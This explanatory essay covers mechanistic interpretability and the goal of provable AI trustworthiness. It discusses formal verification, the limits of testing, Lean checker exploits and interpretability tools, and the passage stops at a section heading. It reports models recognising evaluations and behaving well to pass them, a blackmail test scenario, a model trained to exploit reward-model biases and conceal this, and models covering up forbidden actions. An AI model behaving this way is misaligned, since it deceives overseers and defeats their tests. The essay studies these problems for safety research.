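# From mechanistic interpretability to AI systems with guaranteed trustworthiness

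## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI system is trustworthy?

Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers a trained neural network's weights and activations to explain how the network computes its outputs. Researchers mostly use it to judge whether a model deserves trust. Some hope to make these explanations exact enough to prove mathematically that a system will behave well. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what networks are like inside and partly on what such a proof would have to establish.

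### Inside a trained network

A neural network is in effect a very long arithmetic formula. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or numerical codes for the words of a text, and passes them through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

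Most language models are transformers, which have attention heads as well as neurons. An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. This is how a model can correctly complete a name that appeared a page earlier.

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and a training objective, such as predicting the next word, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network scores well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*,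 the researcher Chris Olah compares this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary file that only a machine can use comfortably. A neural network's weights are like that binary, except that they never had any source code. Interpretability researchers try to recover something like source code from the weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input and see the output, but this doesn't show what the model does on inputs nobody has run. A model that read only 50-word texts, from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would have about 10^235 possible inputs, and no one knows a general shortcut for working out from the weights what a model does on all of them. Human intuition about how a task "must" work is also a poor guide. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock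 face) by using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Researchers look for features and circuits inside a network. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a car. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features more strictly as the basic units of a network's representations, which do not break down into simpler independent factors. The definition is not settled, and Olah told his audience that he had no very compelling one. A circuit is a part of a network, such as a set of neurons or attention heads with their connections, that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. In one of Olah's examples, a car detector in an image network receives strong positive weights from a window detector for the upper part of its field of view and from a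 wheel detector for the lower part. Those weights make sense only once one knows what they connect. Olah's group understood one family of circuits, the curve detectors, well enough to rewrite it from scratch.

Many neurons do not stand for any one thing. A single neuron may respond both to cats and to cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with the others. A toy model shows how this can work. It compresses a list of features *x* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then approximately recovers them as *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and *b* is a list of constants. Suppose *h* has only two numbers, and so is a point in a plane. Two features could take an axis each, but five can share the plane if their directions point to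 the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Switching on one feature also produces a false signal of about 0.31 times its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its two neighbours, and a negative signal for the other two features. ReLU removes the negative signals, and a slightly negative *b* removes the small positive ones. The scheme goes wrong when several features are active together, so it is useful only if features are rarely active, as is the case for most things a text might mention.

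Olah worried that unknown behaviours could suddenly occur until researchers can untangle superposition. This matters for a guarantee because an incomplete account of a network may still be very useful, but it is much less useful as a premise in a proof.

### Diagnose, improve, guarantee

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) lists diagnosing, improving and guaranteeing trustworthiness as aims of mechanistic interpretability. These aims are increasingly ambitious, and they differ in how much error they tolerate. Diagnosis is useful if it catches most dangerous models, and improvement only requires that the model behave measurably better afterwards. But an account that is right about 99% of the network may be useless for a guarantee, because the failure can be in the other 1%.

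The programme is older than the paper, which traces it to a 2013 paper by Omohundro and two talks. The earlier talk, Tegmark's "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence", was scheduled for 18 July 2018 at IJCAI-ECAI (2018), a large AI conference in Stockholm. An audience member's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (Laub, 2018), record its starting point, which was that it is hard to trust AI we do not understand, and that the better we understand it, the better we can steer it. Five days later, Tegmark began a two-year project with an early version of the programme's most ambitious aim. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's summary, *Intelligible Intelligence*, the project was to develop an algorithm that turns networks into the simplest possible conventional code, for people to read or for "traditional formal software verification tools" to analyse.

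Omohundro gave the other talk, *Provably Safe AGI*, at a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT on 7 May 2023. Its summary describes existing alignment methods as very important but too "soft" to provide "hard" guarantees of safety (Omohundro, 2023). In their joint paper later that year, the two expect to reach the guarantee by using interpretability tools to convert what a network has learned into verified code, and they argue that proof is the only path to safe control of very capable AI. Both claims are contentious, but one can ask what a guarantee is without accepting either.

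### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee, in the sense that matters here, is a proved statement that a given system has a given property over a stated set of inputs, under stated assumptions. Write *M* for the system, *X* for the set of inputs, *φ* for the property and *A* for the assumptions. A guarantee that admits no exceptions then has the form:

> If *A* holds, then for every *x* in *X*, the output *M*(*x*) satisfies *φ*.

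A probabilistic guarantee is weaker. It replaces "every *x*" with a way of drawing inputs at random, *D*, and a tolerated failure rate, *ε*:

> If *A* holds and *x* comes from *D*, then *M*(*x*) violates *φ* with probability at most *ε*.

The claim that a system is "provably safe" has a definite meaning only if it is clear which system, property, and inputs it covers, what assumptions it depends on, and whether the result is certain or only probable.

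Tegmark and Omohundro consider a login program easy to specify. The property *φ* could be that the program opens a session only if the user has entered a valid name and password. *X* could be all entries of up to 64 characters, and *A* could be that the processor works as its manual describes and that nobody has altered the stored passwords. A valid proof of this would still give no reason to think the program will keep out an attacker who types 65 characters, because that entry is outside *X*. Extending *X* to entries of any length would rule out a whole family of attacks with hardly a change in the wording. The property needs the same care. A program that refuses everybody satisfies *φ*, because *φ* doesn't require the program to admit users who enter a valid name and password.

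Guarantees of this kind exist for real software. The best known is for seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do with memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that the C code of certain configurations behaves exactly as its specification describes, and on some processors they have extended the proof to the machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining conditions. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and it leaves out some 1,200 lines that start the system up. It also assumes that the hardware works and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof shows that secrets do not leak through the channels included in its model, but the model does not include timing.

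These exclusions matter in practice. seL4's developers report that no one has found a functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use since they finished the correctness proof in 2009. In the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations, such as the version for several processor cores, and small defects in every class of unverified code. A buyer who ran that version on the strength of the single-core proof would have had no guarantee, because a guarantee covers a specific system and the proof was for a different one.

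For AI systems, the property to be guaranteed is hard to specify. Neither "trustworthy" nor "don't drive humanity extinct" is a formula, and Tegmark and Omohundro set the latter aside in favour of narrower problems that someone can state precisely today.

### Why not just test?

Testing is how engineers gain confidence in most things, and it has the great merit of exercising the real system on real hardware. Its limits are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

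(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

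The upper limit that a failure-free record puts on the failure rate is often higher than people expect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, so showing that the new one was as safe would have taken about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

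For some systems, establishing reliability by testing is impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft-style requirements that allow a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets that standard fails about once in ten billion hours, so the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Software that answers one request at a time is easier to test, since three billion trials take about five weeks at a thousand per second. But somebody must also decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli also note takes work. For a question such as whether a long piece of advice was subtly harmful, judging the answers may take much more effort than running the trials.

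Winkler and colleagues object that the rule of three throws away information. Starting from what doctors already knew about the old contrast agent, they calculate a 95% limit of 0.11% for the new one, far below 1.8%, and they argue that an honest estimate should use all the available knowledge. This is a fair point, and it suggests that interpretability could be useful even without providing proof, since knowledge of a network's mechanism might justify a lower limit in the same way. That limit would be only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, however. Winkler and colleagues could draw on a long record of a similar product, and it is not obvious what could replace that record for a new kind of AI model.

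A larger difficulty is that the limit holds only for inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Wright, who study software reliability, describe operational testing as running test cases with the same statistical properties as real use, and the calculation depends on that match. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one particular phrase, and that phrase appears once in a trillion ordinary requests, the model will very likely pass three billion trials without a failure. But an adversary who discovers the phrase can include it in every request, and the same model will then fail 100% of the time for that user.

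A proof can avoid the limits of testing because it does not check cases one by one. For example, checking that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for a billion whole numbers would not establish that it is even for the next. But one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even, however often each *n* comes up in practice and whoever picks it. Proofs about programs likewise reason from the structure of the code to all its possible runs, so they require some understanding of that structure. Testing is still useful alongside proof, and the developers of seL4 run hundreds of tests on every code change to cover the unproved parts and to find out whether the specification describes what they actually wanted.

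### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Formal verification requires a stricter kind of proof than the ordinary kind, which is an argument that persuades experts. The process begins with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of the property a system must have. Someone then proves mathematically that the program or network meets the specification, and writes the proof in a formal language too, so that each step applies one of a fixed list of rules. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows, without needing any insight into why the proof works.

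Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be too hard for anyone. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that consists of 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for a person to read. The validity of a proof therefore doesn't depend on whether its author is brilliant, careless or hostile, or is an AI that nobody understands. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare such a proof to a certificate in cryptography, because anyone or anything may produce it and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it.

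This arrangement is already in use. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. Lean is both a programming language and a system for checking proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, which no one will read through or needs to, because Lean checks the proof.

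Someone has to maintain the proof checker, because it can have bugs too. In the summer of 2026, Lean's checker accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the checker failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition, so an ill-formed expression there could be used to prove anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and they classify the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The usual remedy is to run a second checker written by different programmers, but the same bogus proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the note that accompanied the fix, confirms that one proof could exploit both a bug in Lean's checker and an unrelated bug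 in nanoda. Butler and Finelli had warned, about aircraft software, against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. That assumption looks even weaker when a proof's author can search for a flaw in each checker.

Another trick is to add an extra assumption without tampering with the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a "proof" a few lines long that Lean's editor marked as correct. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code. The compiled version of one text-handling function disagreed with its logical definition when given an extremely distant position in a text, with one returning the whole text and the other returning nothing. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. A single command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed the trick by showing an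 extra entry for the compiled computation.

A checked proof still deserves more trust than an unchecked one. The developers of seL4 say that their proof's assumptions about the hardware and the unverified code are much more likely to cause trouble than the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, that a tool build the proof in isolation, and that more than one checker then replay the proof against that statement. Even then, the user relies on the logic, on the tools not sharing a flaw, and on the statement meaning what its author intended. No checker can confirm what the author intended, so the login program that refuses everybody would pass.

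## How well can researchers judge a model's trustworthiness from its internals?

Diagnosis is the least demanding of the aims that Tegmark and Omohundro list, and researchers already use interpretability for it routinely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines a new model's activations when it audits the model before release. What such audits can establish also matters for the larger hope of guaranteed trustworthiness, because a proof about a network has to start from an account of what the network computes, and these accounts currently come mainly from diagnostic tools.

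### Reading activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for lying, a researcher collects some texts in which the model lies and some in which it is honest, and records the list of activations *h* at one layer for each text. The researcher then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

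comes out close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest texts. A fitted probe costs very little to run, which makes it attractive for monitoring every answer a model gives. But a probe picks up whatever happens to distinguish the lies from the honest texts in the examples, and this may not be what the researcher had in mind. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such admissions and would fail on real strategic deception.

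Even an accurate probe is hard to use when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe flags 99% of lies and 1% of honest answers. Out of a million answers, it would flag 99 of the 100 lies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in a hundred would be a lie.

A probe also requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find properties that nobody thought to ask about. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation list is the sum of a few directions from a much larger stock of overlapping ones, and a sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. It turns *h* into a longer list *f* = ReLU(*Ah* + *c*) and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* = *Df* + *d*. Training adjusts *A*, *c*, *D* and *d* to minimise

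‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, while the sum penalises having many entries of *f* active at once. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two penalties. Each entry of *f* is a candidate feature, which a person or another model labels based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

The reconstruction is never exact, and the error is larger than it looks. A 2024 post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated the effect of replacing *h* with *ĥ* at a single layer of a language model. The model usually predicted the next word only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that most papers obscured this by reporting the rise in prediction error on a linear scale. Error falls very slowly as computing power grows, so a small rise can be equivalent to losing most of the computing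 power used in training. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is difficult to do well, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate a sparse autoencoder.

Circuit tracing builds on these features. Researchers draw an attribution graph for one prompt and one completion. Its nodes are the active features, and its links estimate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output. The estimates use gradients. If a feature has activation *a*, and a tiny increase in *a* raises the output score *y* at the rate ∂*y*/∂*a*, then its estimated contribution is *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*. This is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function, and the features it uses already leave out some information. Each new prompt also needs its own graph.

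Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, gives a quicker reading of the concepts a model represents part-way through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives like the one above, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which helps investigators, but it could still misread unusual inputs, because an average can be good without being accurate for them.

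### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool that explains a model's activations in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation list *h* where a word would normally go and writes a text of fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and outputs a list of numbers *ĥ*, which should be close to *h*. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the explanation can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, but researchers can test whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

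The two copies begin by learning from summaries. The researchers cut texts off at random points, had another Claude model summarise each text up to the cut, and recorded the activation there. The verbaliser learned to go from activation to summary and the reconstructor from summary to activation. After that, the verbaliser proposes explanations of its own, and training makes it more likely to produce those that lead to good reconstructions. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

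FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The reconstructor therefore still cannot recover 20% to 40% of the variance from the text.

This procedure doesn't reward explanations for being true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the score kept rising. The verbaliser and reconstructor could also have developed a private code within normal-looking sentences. To test for this, the team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score dropped only a little, so most of the information seems to come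 from the sentences' ordinary meaning.

The explanations are still often false. When the model reads about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation may name a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, which can be compared with the text itself. Claims that the model suspects a trap or intends to deceive can't be checked this way, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

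### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses and then testing those by other means. Their best example comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and they hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, they referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, which might have been a clue to the language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. They searched the training data and found such examples.

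Other findings needed more interpretation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had already worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for "ends in 91" were active from the start and that the precomputed answer had more influence than the tool's. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, and the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to mislead anyone. That conclusion is sensible, but it is still an interpretation, and it determines whether the episode counts as dishonesty or as a harmless habit of ignoring bad tools.

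Researchers can also test whether an explanation is connected to what the model does next. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, it tends to end the last line with "rabbit", and the explanations mention rabbits before that line begins. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout an explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. So the explanations capture some, but not all, of what influences the output.

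The most important results for judging trustworthiness concern evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate it.

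To measure how common this is, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed awareness in writing. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result slightly above 5% on a single evaluation is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one. When they shifted the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", measured awareness moved in the expected direction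 on all six evaluations they tried.

The measure therefore tracks a model's awareness of being tested, but it does not show how common that awareness is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure detected awareness less often than reading the model's written reasoning would have.

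### A model with a planted secret

Auditors of a real model don't know all the problems it has, so they can't measure how often they miss one. Researchers therefore plant a problem in a model and see which auditors find it. For this purpose, they had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

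Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits as documented biases of reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Agents with the natural language autoencoder succeeded without any access to the training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without access to the training data. They contained a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

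This is a real advance, though the circumstances were favourable. Earlier work had shown that the best layer to examine was just before the middle of the network. When the team trained the autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its explanations mentioned some of the individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar problem would not know which layer to choose. Access to the autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of separate bad habits that agents found, and it gave no benefit to agents that could search only the early training documents, which they did by looking up "reward model". The team had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The revision may well be right, but it favours the new tool. The benchmark also covers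 only one secret in one fairly small model.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a good test result can be misleading. Nanda and colleagues report that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts and took the difference between the activations as a direction for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the intervention only partially suppressed the awareness, or lower, because altering a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour.

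A clean record in ordinary testing at least yields an upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three. An inspection of the internals that finds nothing yields no such limit unless one knows how often the inspection would detect a problem that was there. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an inspection detects it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance that the model has a hidden objective anyway is

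0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9)

This is about 1% if *d* is 90%, but about 8% if *d* is 20%, in which case the inspection has hardly changed anything. Benchmarks with planted secrets can be used to estimate *d* for planted secrets. Nobody knows whether that estimate applies to a problem that arose on its own in a larger model, or to one that nobody has imagined.

High reconstruction scores can't rule out a rare dangerous feature either, because they are averages. Suppose such a feature is active on one input in a trillion and the explanations omit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one, so two vectors are never more than 2 apart, and mistaking one for another adds at most 4 to the squared error. Averaged over a trillion inputs, that is at most four trillionths. An autoencoder could score 0.999 and still miss the one feature that an attacker would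 want to find. Today's scores are 0.6 to 0.8, so the explanations could omit far more than that.

Sampling tokens can also miss signs of awareness. If they show up at 1% of the tokens in a response, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of including none of them. The team gives a similar reason for the low reading on the blackmail evaluation, where the model expressed its suspicion in a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. Reading every token would fix this but take more computation. It would not help with a problem at another layer or an explanation that is fluent but wrong.

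### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues say they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They list several obstacles. Features seem to be in superposition across layers as well as within them. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part was doing. The approximation error of sparse autoencoders does not appear to be going away. Models now also reason at length and use outside tools, which makes the process to be explained much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

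The team changed its mind about sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving their reconstruction scores, but later found that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, the researchers had expected a probe built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody was looking for. The team now wants researchers to test every project on a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal, and to try the simplest methods first. For example, the direction that exposed Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

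Anthropic followed a year later. Its interpretability team had aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it and run them in production. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

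Much of Lindsey's case is that interpretability is needed because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped that interpretability would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful, but the company's researchers now put more of their effort into partial understanding that they can use soon.

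These decisions are stronger evidence of where two leading teams expect their work to be most useful than of what is possible. Nanda and colleagues write that they can't rule out success for the more ambitious goals, which they call one bet among several, and they do not ask others to stop pursuing them.

### Impossible, or only too slow?

People who doubt ambitious interpretability may think that fully understanding a large network is impossible, or that nobody will manage it in time to matter. Slow progress so far supports the second doubt. Showing that full understanding is impossible would require an argument about the nature of networks or of people.

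In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and doubt that anyone can compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study a model's overall representations from the top down. A commenter on a different essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, goes further, arguing that AI systems absorb so much of reality's detail that no human mind can hold it all. The commenter also rejects the weaker goal of letting a person answer any particular question, given enough time. To be sure of the answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which would again require all the detail.

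The limits of human memory matter less for a guarantee than this argument suggests. An account of a network could be far too long for any person to take in, like the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and still serve as part of a proof if one machine produced it and another checked it. But a machine's account must rule out hidden structure, just as a person's must, because anything it leaves unexplained could break the property being proved.

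*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a member of OpenAI's interpretability team wrote in a personal capacity in December 2025, mostly responds to the doubt about timing. Its author concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt. Partial methods are like debugging a program with print statements, which give a few bits of information at a time and often mislead. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Understanding why a safety method works also gives some warning of when it will stop working, which matters if future AI differs a lot from today's.

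The essay also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a network's real activations with those an explanation predicts and check whether performance holds up. They can also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing method scores zero. The author finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty to measure, and blames the slow progress partly on incentives, since a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues would instead judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Their standard suits diagnosis, but a guarantee needs something closer to the strict tests, because success on a practical task rarely depends on explaining the last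 few per cent of a network's performance.

The essay compares older and newer circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the neurons. OpenAI has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. These circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers fix everything outside the circuit at its average value. The author admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new, sparse networks for the purpose instead of explaining an existing one.

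The author then proposes that researchers with good enough measures could build a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018. Studying it would reveal recurring patterns that would make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build, and so on for larger models. Methods too demanding for the largest models would still be useful, because they would show researchers what to look for. The plan depends on the patterns recurring. If larger models mostly add new kinds of mechanism, each step could take more work than the last, and nobody has yet taken the first step. Several commenters nevertheless want the work to continue. One argues that using a partial tool to correct a model gives the model an incentive to hide what the tool detects, and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade. The same commenter thinks AI could take over much of the labour, which would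 weaken any forecast based on how fast people have worked so far.

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its own early findings. He and Olah had found a circuit in an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination back out, so it contained no hidden feature. He attributes most of the network's tangled appearance to weak tools and a design flaw in its later layers. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Neurons that detect several things usually started with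 one and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. If the new figures hold up, they remove one of the main reasons to think large networks are beyond understanding. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activations. A network of this size has more than a million neurons, so even 2% is tens of thousands. Researchers can also know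 what activates a neuron without knowing everything that later layers do with its output.

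## How can understanding a network be turned into a proof about it?

An explanation of a network describes something simpler than the network, so proving something about the network requires showing how far it can differ from the explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to do this and tried it on very small transformers. A compact proof establishes something about a network's performance and is far shorter than a proof that runs the network on every input. Their experiment started a small line of research, and the obstacle they met still limits what such proofs can cover.

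### The theorem and its proof

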